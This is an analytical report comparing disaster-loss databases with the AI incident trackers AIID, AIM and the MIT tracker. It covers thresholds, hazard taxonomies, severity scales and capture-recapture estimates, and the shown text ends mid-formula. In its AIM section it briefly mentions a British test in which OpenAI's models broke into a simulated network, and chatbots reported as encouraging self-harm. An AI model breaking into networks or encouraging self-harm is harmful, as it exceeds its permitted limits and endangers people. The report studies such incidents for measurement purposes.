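UN risk reports use the term *extensive risk* for frequent losses scattered over a wide area, and *intensive risk* for rare losses concentrated in a few places. OSSO's *Análisis del riesgo extensivo* (2010), a background study for the UN's 2011 global risk report, set the threshold between the two at 25 deaths or 600 destroyed houses in a single entry.

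The study used 21 DesInventar databases from Latin America, Asia and Africa. For each one, the analysts estimated a threshold, the death toll that only 0.27% of entries would exceed. That is the share of values in a normal distribution that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Disaster losses do not follow a normal distribution, so the analysts used bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 random samples with replacement from each database to see how much the estimate varied. They then took the median of the 21 national thresholds.

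OSSO had rejected the Colombian study's cut-off, based on 3.5 standard deviations, as arbitrary, but its own choice of 0.27% is hardly less so. The national thresholds ranged from three deaths in Costa Rica to 5,045 in Iran, and weighting their average by the number of entries would have set the overall threshold at 99 deaths instead of 25.

With a cut-off of 25 deaths or 600 houses, small losses made up 99% of the entries for weather and geological hazards, but only 8% of the deaths and 14% of the destroyed houses. These figures support the original hypothesis much less than the Colombian results do. The lower cut-off explains some of the difference, because it moves medium-sized disasters into the "intensive" group. A few catastrophes also dominate the data, and the databases for Indonesia, Iran and Mozambique contain two-thirds of all the deaths. Whether small disasters add up to as much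 as large ones therefore depends on the country, the kind of loss and the definition of "small".

Even so, small losses matter to policy because they tend to fall repeatedly on poor people. A government that wants to prevent mass deaths has good reason to concentrate on rare events, for example by strengthening buildings and planning evacuations in known danger zones. These measures would do little for a farming district that loses part of its harvest to floods every few years. Marulanda and colleagues recommend considering risk in local land-use plans, protecting river basins, and setting up collective insurance for poor communities.

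Public aid in Colombia went mainly to the victims of famous disasters. Rehabilitation cost about $360 million after the Nevado del Ruiz eruption and $857 million after the Quindío earthquake. People hit by small disasters sometimes received humanitarian aid, but no substantial help to rebuild.

Small and large losses also have to be estimated with different methods. Thirty years of records are enough to show how often a district floods, but they provide little information about an eruption that happens once in several centuries. When OSSO analysed only Colombia's geological disasters, the estimated threshold was 1,162 deaths, with a 90% confidence interval from 143 to 22,942, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

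Velásquez, Cardona and colleagues deal with this by combining two methods in a *loss exceedance curve*, a graph of how often losses exceed a given amount. They use past records to estimate the part of the curve for small and moderate losses, and models of events that may not have happened yet to estimate the part for extreme losses.

### The cost of having no threshold

Recording every damaged roof takes far more work than recording ten large disasters, and countries differ in how much of that work they can do. According to In Development, Peru's database relies on a single source, which covers events near Lima far better than those in remote areas.

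Entry counts are therefore hard to compare between countries. In OSSO's data, Costa Rica has 11,057 entries and 516 deaths, while Bolivia, with about twice as many people, has 2,539 entries and 1,159 deaths. Costa Rica may have many more minor disasters, or its compilers may record them more thoroughly.

Definitions also vary between governments. Some count everyone in a disaster zone as affected, while others count only people who lost their homes. PreventionWeb's *New UN database to help countries tap climate 'loss and damage' fund* adds that governments define hazards differently and that DesInventar lacks specific data on vulnerable groups. In Development reports that some comparisons of EM-DAT with DesInventar found that the two databases' damage figures differed by more than 20% in most cases.

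A clear advantage of a detailed database is that researchers can apply a threshold to it later. They can drop every event with fewer than ten deaths and compare countries on the rest, but they can't recover small events from a list that never included them. Before filtering, they have to know which entries belong to the same event. If an earthquake kills six people in each of five towns, a researcher who filters the municipal entries separately will discard all five and lose a disaster with 30 deaths.

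### DELTA Resilience

DesInventar's successor, DELTA Resilience, could make this much easier. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) launched it in 2025 with the UN Development Programme and the World Meteorological Organization. According to UNDRR's *Disaster losses and damages tracking*, the system has no minimum threshold, and countries can still record losses at local level. Each hazardous event also has a unique identifier, and staff can link local losses to it. For the earthquake above, an analyst could add up the deaths in the five towns before applying a ten-death threshold.

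DELTA's designers also want countries to use the same definitions. Users choose hazards from a shared international classification and can record a victim's age, sex and disability together. An analyst could then count the deaths of disabled women over 60, which is impossible with separate totals for women, disabled people and the elderly. The design follows a statistical framework for disasters. In March, Waatea News' *United Nations adopts global framework to measure disaster risk and impacts* (2026) reported that the UN had endorsed this framework.

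A conversion tool translates old DesInventar records into the new categories. The tool preserves decades of work, but it cannot add events missing from those records, such as a landslide in the Colombian Amazon that newspapers never reported.

Governments keep control of their data. They can run the software on their own servers and decide what to share, or keep their existing system and adopt only the methods and standards. UNDRR names Syria as one of the first countries to implement DELTA. National control probably makes governments more willing to take part, but worldwide comparison then depends on what each one agrees to release.

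DELTA's rollout is still at an early stage. In October 2026, UNDRR listed implementation as under way in 35 countries and in preparation in 11, with another 27 engaged. UNDRR's annual report for 2025 says that 113 countries use the databases that DELTA builds on. The software is available on request as a beta release.

Progress also varies between countries. Ghana's disaster agency, NADMO, already hosts its own site, *DELTA Resilience*. UNDRR's *Arab States accelerate disaster loss and damage data* (2025) describes the two-day workshop in Doha, for 18 countries, that began the rollout in the Arab states. Officials from Seychelles, Mauritius and Madagascar met in January 2026 to practise using the system and draw up national work plans, according to PreventionWeb's *Strengthening disaster data systems in the Indian Ocean* (2026).

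A country's losses may appear to jump in the year it adopts DELTA if newly trained staff start recording small landslides that their predecessors ignored. Compilers could mark the date of the change in the data, much as EM-DAT's staff label their older rows. They could also run the old and new systems side by side for a year or two to see how much of the jump came from the new method.

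## Two AI incident trackers: what they record and what they miss

AIID and AIM set no minimum number of deaths or injuries for an entry, so their entry rules resemble DesInventar's more than EM-DAT's. But a harm can reach either tracker only after somebody has published an account of it. At AIID, people then read the account and decide what to record, while AIM uses software for almost every step.

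### How AIID's editors make a record

In August 2026 Australia's ABC reported that an AI tool transcribing Rebecca Green's appointment with a urologist had wrongly noted that she used psychedelic mushrooms. By 21 September the AI Incident Database had listed the case as Incident 1695.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how an incident enters the database. Anyone can submit an article through a public form, with its author, date and full text. An editor first looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor checks that the source describes a specific event and an identifiable AI system, and considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without that system. The harm must also go beyond ordinary inconvenience, so thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage do not qualify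 on their own. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and tags who built the system, who used it and who was harmed.

The editors' definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and they do not decide whether an allegation is true, which is why so many titles contain the word "reportedly". A near harm is one that something outside the system prevented, such as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not count, because the safeguard worked as designed.

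The database has four main units:

- A *report* is a single source document, such as the ABC article.
- An *incident* is the harmful event itself, under one number. Later articles, lawsuits and official inquiries join it as further reports.
- An *issue* is a danger that has not yet led to a known harmful event, such as a laboratory demonstration that attackers could fool a certain kind of model.
- A *variant* is a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a known incident.

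Editors can record repeats of one chatbot's mistake as variants of a single incident instead of writing a new record for each. But they may open separate incidents when the victims, places or official responses seem worth distinguishing. They may also record both a disinformation campaign and one notable fake within it. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on what editors think later users will want to find.

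According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions AIID had received by spring 2026. Most of these contributors pass on articles they happen to read, although some also use keyword alerts and translation tools.

### How AIM's software makes a record

AIM starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software retrieves events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as AI incidents, AI hazards or unrelated.

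The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. An event that starts out as an AI incident becomes an AI hazard if two of its three articles read like warnings about the future. The label can therefore depend on how journalists framed the story.

Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and adds labels for the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, selected according to each outlet's rank in its own country. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

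The process runs daily and adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Four days may be long enough to capture coverage of a car crash, but court cases and investigations go on for years.

AIM's record also has a break, much like those in EM-DAT's. Before November 2024 the OECD selected events with older machine-learning methods, and it has been relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. Until that work is complete, a rise in recorded events across the break could come from the change of method. Another break could follow whenever the OECD replaces these language models, because a new model may distinguish AI hazards from unrelated news differently.

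### Why the totals cannot be compared or added

On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 AI incidents and hazards. AIID's incident numbers had reached 1697 by 21 September, but the database probably held slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors merge duplicate records.

AIM also grows much faster. The OECD list had about 17,048 entries when the newest was dated 16 September, so it gained about 33 a day from then until the start of December. AIID gained 148 incident numbers between May and July, or 1.6 a day (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

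A check on one narrow topic suggests that AIID does not miss nine-tenths of what AIM finds. For *A pragmatic classification framework*, researchers searched both trackers for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. AIM had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and composite records (single entries that cover many harms or a general trend).

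Of AIID's 12 matching entries for the same year, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite records, so the smaller database held more individual cases than the larger one. The searches were not identical and the topic is a small part of either tracker, so the 77-to-3 ratio does not apply to AIM as a whole. But it shows that the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

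When AIM's software groups articles, it sometimes splits one event across two entries or combines unrelated events in one. Its list for 1 December has an entry on a breach of Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents. The same breach seems to appear again in a second entry, which combines it with an unrelated British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The explanation under the second entry wrongly treats the test as harm that had already occurred.

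AI hazards make up a large share of AIM's total. In spring 2026 it had 9,218 AI incidents and 5,312 AI hazards. Of the 20 newest entries on 2 December, eight were AI hazards, including a warning from Denmark's central bank, new Chinese export controls on robots, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. A user can filter these out, but the remaining entries would still not match AIID's incidents, because the two trackers draw the line in different places. Under their published rules and recent practice, they would handle the same material roughly like this:

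| Material | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| A voice-clone fraud that a bank employee stops | Incident (near harm) | AI hazard, if nobody came to harm |
| A regulator's general warning about AI | Issue, or no record | AI hazard |
| A lawsuit over a death already on record | Another report on the same incident | Probably a new entry |
| A study of harm to many unnamed victims | Issue | Sometimes one AI incident |

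The last row comes from a real AIM entry, a single AI incident filed under Romania for UN reports that criminal networks use AI to recruit girls for sexual exploitation. The entry covers an unknown number of victims and places.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to bring AIID's "issues" into line with the OECD's "AI hazards". That would help, but AIID would still class near harms as incidents.

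The trackers also differ on how large a part AI must play for an incident to be included. AIM includes a leak of personal data from South Korean parole records. People had unmasked the data with AI tools and also by copying and pasting. AIID's editors might well reject this case, since the data would probably have leaked without AI.

Dates are another problem because the two trackers assign them differently. AIID's editors prefer the date of the harmful event and use an article's publication date only as a last resort. In September 2026 they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife in 2022. That addition raised AIID's count for 2022. AIM's dates mostly follow news coverage. It lists New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual images from the chatbot Grok under 1 December 2026, even though the state alleges that the company had ignored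 repeated warnings before then.

Adding the two totals would be worse than comparing them, because both trackers rely mainly on the press and many events would be counted twice. AIM takes in only news, in several languages, while AIID's contributors also submit court filings, academic papers and social media posts, so each list has cases that the other lacks. Finding out how many would require matching the entries one by one.

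### The known failures of disaster records

AIID accepts minor harms, including an unjustified account suspension and a court filing that a lawyer had to correct. Rebecca Green's false medical note would never meet a threshold like EM-DAT's ten deaths, but it entered the database because she read the note and a broadcaster covered her story. Patients who never see similar errors in their notes can't tell a reporter about them. The press also applies a threshold when it chooses which stories to cover, but unlike EM-DAT's, that threshold is neither written down nor held constant.

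AIID's editors need an event with clear boundaries, but some of the worst harms build slowly and have none. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. AIID records all of this as one incident, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the tension between keeping a single record and keeping one for every family. AIM's four-day window suits such cases even less.

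Some harm cannot be traced to a particular victim. A video site's recommendations may make political debate more hostile without anyone being able to show that they hurt a given viewer. AIID includes some such cases, which Paeth and colleagues describe as perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare with others.

Atherton and McGregor say that AIID probably overrepresents rich countries, well-known companies and English-language reporting. They advise editors to search local outlets, and one of the five incidents on the September front page relied on a Swiss article in German. AIM's automated collection should cover more countries and languages. Its 20 newest entries in December included two each from Egypt and South Korea and one from Bangladesh, but eight were from the United States and none were from sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. Twenty entries are far too few to measure coverage,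 but the pattern resembles EM-DAT's heatwave record, which is most complete where institutions are strong.

According to AIM's front page, AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall even when the number of reported incidents rises. If AI news events doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 a month while AI incidents and AI hazards rose from 300 to 450, their share would fall from 3% to 2.25%, despite a 50% increase in their number. The share may have dropped simply because newspapers ran more stories about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

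Media attention also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides AIM's material into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some grew as a share of coverage, some came and went, and some declined. Because the paper measures shares, a theme can decline while its number of cases rises.

Editors' interests also affect the counts at AIID. An earlier roundup by Atherton lists 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026, compared with 148 for May to July. The 37% increase could reflect more harm, more press coverage or more hours of editing. The September front page had two cases of police officers using licence-plate readers to track women, one of them nearly four years old. It is sensible to look for cases similar to a recent one, but doing so raises the count for that topic.

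AIID's form has no fields for the number of deaths, people affected or money lost. An editor may mention such figures in the description, but analysts then have to extract them from the text. AIM's entries have labels for the type of harm, such as "Psychological" or "Economic/Property", but any numbers appear only in the summary. According to the Canadian entry, the breach affected 4,600 people and organisations, but a user has to read every entry to calculate a total.

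The AI trackers are well behind EM-DAT in this respect. Most EM-DAT events lack damage figures, but researchers can calculate how many lack them and which countries those events come from. They can't do the same with AIID because it has no loss fields. Its total counts a fatal crash and a false rumour about an actor equally, as one incident each.

Atherton and McGregor themselves warn against using incident counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. McGregor was less careful in a June 2026 blog post, where he called AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms". The guide's description of AIID as a selective archive is more accurate.

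### What 1,331 incidents involving children can support

Researchers still need to use these records because nothing better exists for many harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* carefully compiles 1,331 public reports of AI events in which a child plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. After duplicates were removed, 1,143 of the reports came from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from AIID.

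AIM therefore supplied 86% of the cases, 24 times as many as AIID. This ratio doesn't measure how well each tracker covers children, because AIM is a far larger list overall. The split also depends on which tracker the researchers credited when several had the same case.

Two researchers independently classified each case by the harm to the child and the type of failure, then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150 cases, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for type of failure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the study presents its findings about failures as provisional.

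The researchers could identify the type of harm to the individual child in 1,219 cases. Harm to dignity and identity was the most common, with 475 cases, followed by psychological harm with 409. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together made up 447 cases, a third of the whole collection. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79.

The study limits its claims to harms that surface in public reports, where sexualised images appear almost six times as often as compulsive use. That ratio does not show how common each harm is, because the two are not equally likely to be reported. When pupils share fake nude pictures of their classmates, there is a specific event for the news to cover and often a police inquiry, while a teenager's dependence on a chatbot seldom becomes a news story.

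It lists other limits too. The sources are mostly in English, and the researchers did not record countries, so the results are not globally representative. A single product can generate many cases, and the trackers may list related events separately. Every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company, and none comes from a child.

More than 400 reports are still ample evidence that sexual images of children made or spread with AI are a serious problem, whatever their share of the total. Individual cases also show something about causes, even without a reliable count. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make nude images of girls who had never used it, so age checks on the girls' own accounts could not have protected them.

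### Estimating what both lists missed

Two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose one list of harms has 200 cases and another has 150, with 60 in common. The first list has caught 60 of the second list's 150 cases, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all harms, the first should have caught 40% of those as well. The total is then 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general:

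estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Together the two lists contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different cases, which leaves 210 that are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then count the marked fish in a second. Epidemiologists use it to correct incomplete disease registers.

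The method requires both lists to use the same definition and the analyst to match their cases correctly. Every case must also have some chance of being recorded, and cases on one list must be no more likely than other cases to be on the second. AIID and AIM fail the last two conditions badly.

*A pragmatic classification framework* describes six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The first four stages are largely the same for both trackers. A harm that fails at one of them is missing from both lists and doesn't affect the overlap between them.

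Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms in a year and newspapers report 300 of them. List A includes 200 of these 300 and list B includes 150. If the two compilers choose cases from the news independently, their lists will share about 100 cases, and the formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300. This is the number of harms reported in newspapers, so the estimate leaves out the other 700.

In practice the estimate would probably be below 300, because famous cases are likely to be on both lists, which increases the overlap. With 120 shared cases instead of 100, the formula gives 250, fewer than the newspapers reported. Missed matches raise the estimate. If an analyst in the first example recognised only 40 of the 60 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. AIM's duplicates and composite records make such errors very likely.

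A careful comparison of AIID and AIM could still show roughly how many press-reported cases both missed. To estimate how many cases the press did not report, researchers need at least one list that does not depend on journalists, such as hospital records, helpline calls or complaints to companies. These sources are not fully independent of the press, since a complaint can lead to a lawsuit that makes the news, but they would include many people who never speak to a reporter.

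### Why companies and governments have not shared their data

AIID's founders expected companies and governments to contribute records of this kind. Eight years after he began work on the database, founder Sean McGregor concedes that this has not happened as he hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he puts much of the blame on legal liability (McGregor, 2026).

A person suing for damages has to show that they were harmed. A company's incident record describes the harm and its causes, and the person's lawyers may be able to demand it as evidence. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have a strong reason not to write it down. McGregor thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies do keep user complaints,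 bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Liability is a convincing explanation for why companies do not volunteer their records, but it need not stop them from sharing records when the law requires it. Carmakers also face lawsuits over crashes, and they still sent American officials hundreds of reports on driver-assistance systems once reporting became mandatory.

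McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could well make products safer, but it would add little to public statistics because the companies would keep the incidents private.

Governments have a different problem, in his view, because collecting evidence of harm that could cost powerful companies money is much harder politically than collecting reports of security flaws in software. They have collected security reports for decades, and both companies and officials see the benefit, but there is no tradition of treating software's outputs as products whose harms a government should track. Existing AI reporting laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. He therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection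 once they have the staff and experience.

This approach has merit because a modest system that works is better than an ambitious one that never launches. A consistent record of one kind of incident could be used to measure trends, which AIID cannot. The label would also make it clear to readers that the figures don't cover all AI harm.

The first argument against starting with security incidents is that this would leave out many of the people harmed. In the study of children, only 75 of the 1,331 cases involved harm to an individual's privacy, identity or information security, and not all of those would count as security incidents. The system would therefore miss most of the sexual images, the psychological harm and the false accusations. It would also miss harm to many adults, such as the families in the Dutch benefits scandal, which involved no hacking.

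Disaster statistics also suggest that partial coverage can distort priorities. Droughts may look cheap in American loss databases partly because officials recorded the cost of floods more thoroughly. If a government publishes precise figures for AI security incidents and none for psychological harm, ministers and budget officials will probably give more weight to security incidents, even if it labels the figures as incomplete.

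A system designed for security could also be hard to extend. Security teams need to know which flaw an attacker used and whether a fix exists, while counting harm requires knowing how many people were hurt, how badly, and how many were exposed. McGregor acknowledges that the two communities have different priorities and methods, and that forcing either one's rules on the other slows adoption. That weakens his proposal, because staff and software chosen for security reports may be of limited use for other reports. The political resistance he describes would remain in the meantime, and companies could point to the security system as proof that the government already collects reports of AI incidents.

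A government could reduce these risks by starting with security and one other area together, preferably one where an institution already collects reports. For instance, hospitals that record medical errors could add a field for whether an AI system was involved and another for the harm to the patient. Rebecca Green's false note might then have been counted even if she had never called a journalist.

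## The UN hazard list and AI taxonomies: separating cause from harm

A hospital's record of AI errors and a bank's record of AI fraud can contribute to one national total only if both use the same categories. Disaster agencies had a similar problem in 2019, when none of the many existing hazard lists covered the full scope of the Sendai Framework. That May, UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, set up a working group to write a common list.

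### How a hazard gets onto the list

The group compiled 302 hazards from existing glossaries, and in 2021 more than 200 authors published a Hazard Information Profile for each one. According to UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a hazard had to pass three tests:

- it has the potential to affect a community;
- it has a location and a duration that someone can measure;
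- people can take measures against it, both in advance and in response.

The group left compound and cascading hazards out of the list. A tropical storm can cause a mudflow that floods the sewers and starts a cholera outbreak. If "storm with cholera" had its own entry, one compiler might record the deaths there and another under cholera. The list instead has a separate entry for each stage, and since 2025 the profiles have included a diagram showing which hazards can trigger which others.

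The group also left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change. Climate change makes floods and heatwaves more likely, so if it were on the list, compilers could file the same deaths under either the driver or the hazard. The group excluded complex human activities too, where it could not identify a single hazard or a small set of them. These exclusions are not strict, because the current list includes sea level rise, which looks much like a driver, and "Natech", the term for industrial accidents that natural hazards trigger.

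About 330 authors and reviewers worked on the 2025 revision. Their draft had 282 hazards, and the final version in UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) has 281. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) divides them into eight types: biological (83), meteorological and hydrological (53), technological (50), chemical (27), geological (25), environmental (24), extraterrestrial (10) and societal (9). The counts are a poor guide to how much harm each type does, because dozens of diseases have their own entries while most violence outside war is grouped into one.

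### Keeping old and new records comparable

The list became shorter mainly because the reviewers merged entries. The 2021 version had four tsunami entries, distinguished by what set off the wave, such as an earthquake or a volcano. The reviewers combined them because a tsunami has the same characteristics and effects whatever triggers it.

Each hazard has a six-character code. Phishing is TL0107, where TL stands for technological, 01 for the cyber group and 07 for the hazard. A future reviewer could add another cyber hazard as TL0108 without renumbering the rest. The 2021 codes did not allow this, so the revision replaced them, and tropical cyclones changed from MH0057 to MH0309. The new codes are meant to last, but anyone with older records needs the published table to convert them. In the published examples, every old code has 00 after the letters and the new ones do not, so an analyst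 can tell which version a record uses.

Each profile also gives a definition and common synonyms, which help compilers classify the same event the same way. Officials in the Maldives used the profiles to match local names for hazards to the international terms. The reviewers wrote general "chapeau" profiles for hazards too minor or numerous to have their own entries. A leak of phosphine, for example, now belongs under toxic gases.

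A conversion table works well for merged categories, since an analyst can add the four kinds of tsunami together, but not when reviewers redraw the boundaries, as they did with the eight original cyber hazards. They kept malware, data breaches and cyberbullying, and reorganised the other five, including misconfigured software and hazards from internet-connected devices, into four new entries: advanced persistent threats (long, targeted intrusions), denial of service, supply chain attacks and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access). An old record about a hacked security camera could belong under several of these, and a compiler would have to reread the original report to decide. The new entries all describe deliberate attacks, so accidental software failures no longer have an obvious place in the group.

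Small errors in a hazard list can also affect results. In the online list, surface rupture has a code from the ground failure group, GH0311, but the label "Other Geohazard", so an analyst who groups records by code will get different totals from one who groups them by label.

### Would AI harms pass the tests?

None of the 281 hazard names on the UN list refers to AI, algorithms or automated decisions. Someone compiling loss records would probably file a self-driving car crash under road traffic accidents, and a voice-cloning fraud under "Social Engineering - Phishing".

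This treatment may suit many AI harms. The reviewers' reasoning about tsunamis suggests that a fraud should have the same code whether the fraudster imitated a voice with or without software. Compilers could then record AI as a trigger in a separate field. But this works only for harms already on the list, which has no entry for wrongful decisions by officials. So the three tests are worth applying directly to some AI harms.

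Voice-clone fraud meets the criteria for the UN hazard list. It can reach anyone with a phone, and the time of each call and the address of each victim can be recorded. Banks can delay suspicious transfers and sometimes recover the money afterwards.

Measuring AI's part in fraud is much harder. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, a related crime. In 2025 the FBI received about 73,000 of these, with losses of $8.65 billion. Only about 4,400 of them, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. AI's share of the complaints could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 85%. Complaints also understate the amount of fraud, as surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud in the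 United States report it to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

*Biased benefit decisions* also meet the criteria. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed thousands of families, and a benefits office knows the date, recipient and amount of every decision. The office can test a system for bias before using it and repay people afterwards. Bias usually becomes visible only across many decisions, so a sensible record would cover the whole period the faulty system was in use and state how many people it affected.

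The rule against complex human activities is a bigger obstacle. Both officials and an algorithm were at fault in the Dutch case, so reviewers might not accept "algorithmic bias" as a single hazard. A narrower entry, such as "wrongful automated decisions", would have a better chance of being accepted.

*Gradual loss of trust in information* probably fails the measurement test. Pollsters can track trust in the news by country and year, but there is no agreed way to tell how much of a fall AI caused. Its slowness doesn't rule it out, since sea level rise is on the list and tide gauges can measure it. The loss could affect whole countries, and governments can respond by teaching media literacy or requiring labels on AI-made images. But it also resembles a driver, because much of the damage would come through other events, such as people ignoring a genuine flood warning.

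### What the AI taxonomies sort

The UN list classifies hazards, while loss databases record deaths and damage in separate fields. AI taxonomies differ in whether they classify causes, harms or both.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for, such as recognising faces, what technology it used, and why it failed, such as too little training data. News reports rarely explain this fully, so annotators can mark a label as "known" or "potential". *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) adds that annotators can cite the passage that supports a label.

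The causal taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks, is simpler. It classifies harms by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment.

MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven risk areas. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the totals for 1,498 AIID incidents in June 2026:

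| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 |
| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 |

Sidhu and colleagues group this taxonomy with those that classify harm. Mylius (2025), who built a tool to apply the taxonomy, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it covers types of risk and has no categories for physical injury or financial loss. Its domains mix causes, such as "malicious actors", with harms, such as "discrimination and toxicity". Each incident gets only one domain, and a racist deepfake could go under either of these.

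The harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) focuses on what people suffered. It requires someone or something that experienced harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. It also separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds in the Dutch case, where families lost money and were also treated unequally.

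Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can use several taxonomies at once because each helps answer a different question. That is reasonable if people fill them in, but Krawczyk and colleagues report that AIID's taxonomy fields are optional and that most records contain only basic details.

### Thirteen harms and five levels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to fill this gap. In the original version, as Mylius describes it, a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic first read the AIID reports on an incident, summarised them, listed the harms and assigned the MIT categories. It then rated the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only the structured list of harms because commentary in the news reports had led to mistakes. It also wrote a short justification for each decision, which lets people trace errors.

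The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories. Ten come from CSET's work: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The team later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An incident can fall into several categories, so adding up the category totals would count some incidents more than once. The scale rates incidents individually, so it misses harm that builds up across many events, such as a gradual loss of trust.

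Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, from the US standards agency, gives thresholds adapted from CSET and Mylius:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
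| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Large-scale loss of life, under 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The levels are so wide that the death toll of a typical accident could rise from two to 90 without changing its rating. The level names also differ between scales. On an older severity scale in the AI Incident Database, an incident is "severe" if a small number of people died or nearly died, but on NIST's version a few deaths are "substantial". Anyone who joined the two sets of records by level name would see a false fall in severe incidents.

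Analysts also cannot add levels together. Mylius does not claim that level 3 for privacy is as bad as level 3 for physical harm, and the step from level 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

The lowest level, "Negligible", causes a further problem because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels and found the highest index, 0.461, for environmental harm. They suggest that high-scoring categories may deserve closer examination, but warn that a high score does not mean greater severity. Their formula would give 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm scores close to that because almost every incident has the same, very low rating. It ranks last on their other measure, which rises with severity.

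### How well coders agree

Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a more formal test. Two experts independently coded ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers. The team compared the answers of eight language models with these.

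For severity, the team used a quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

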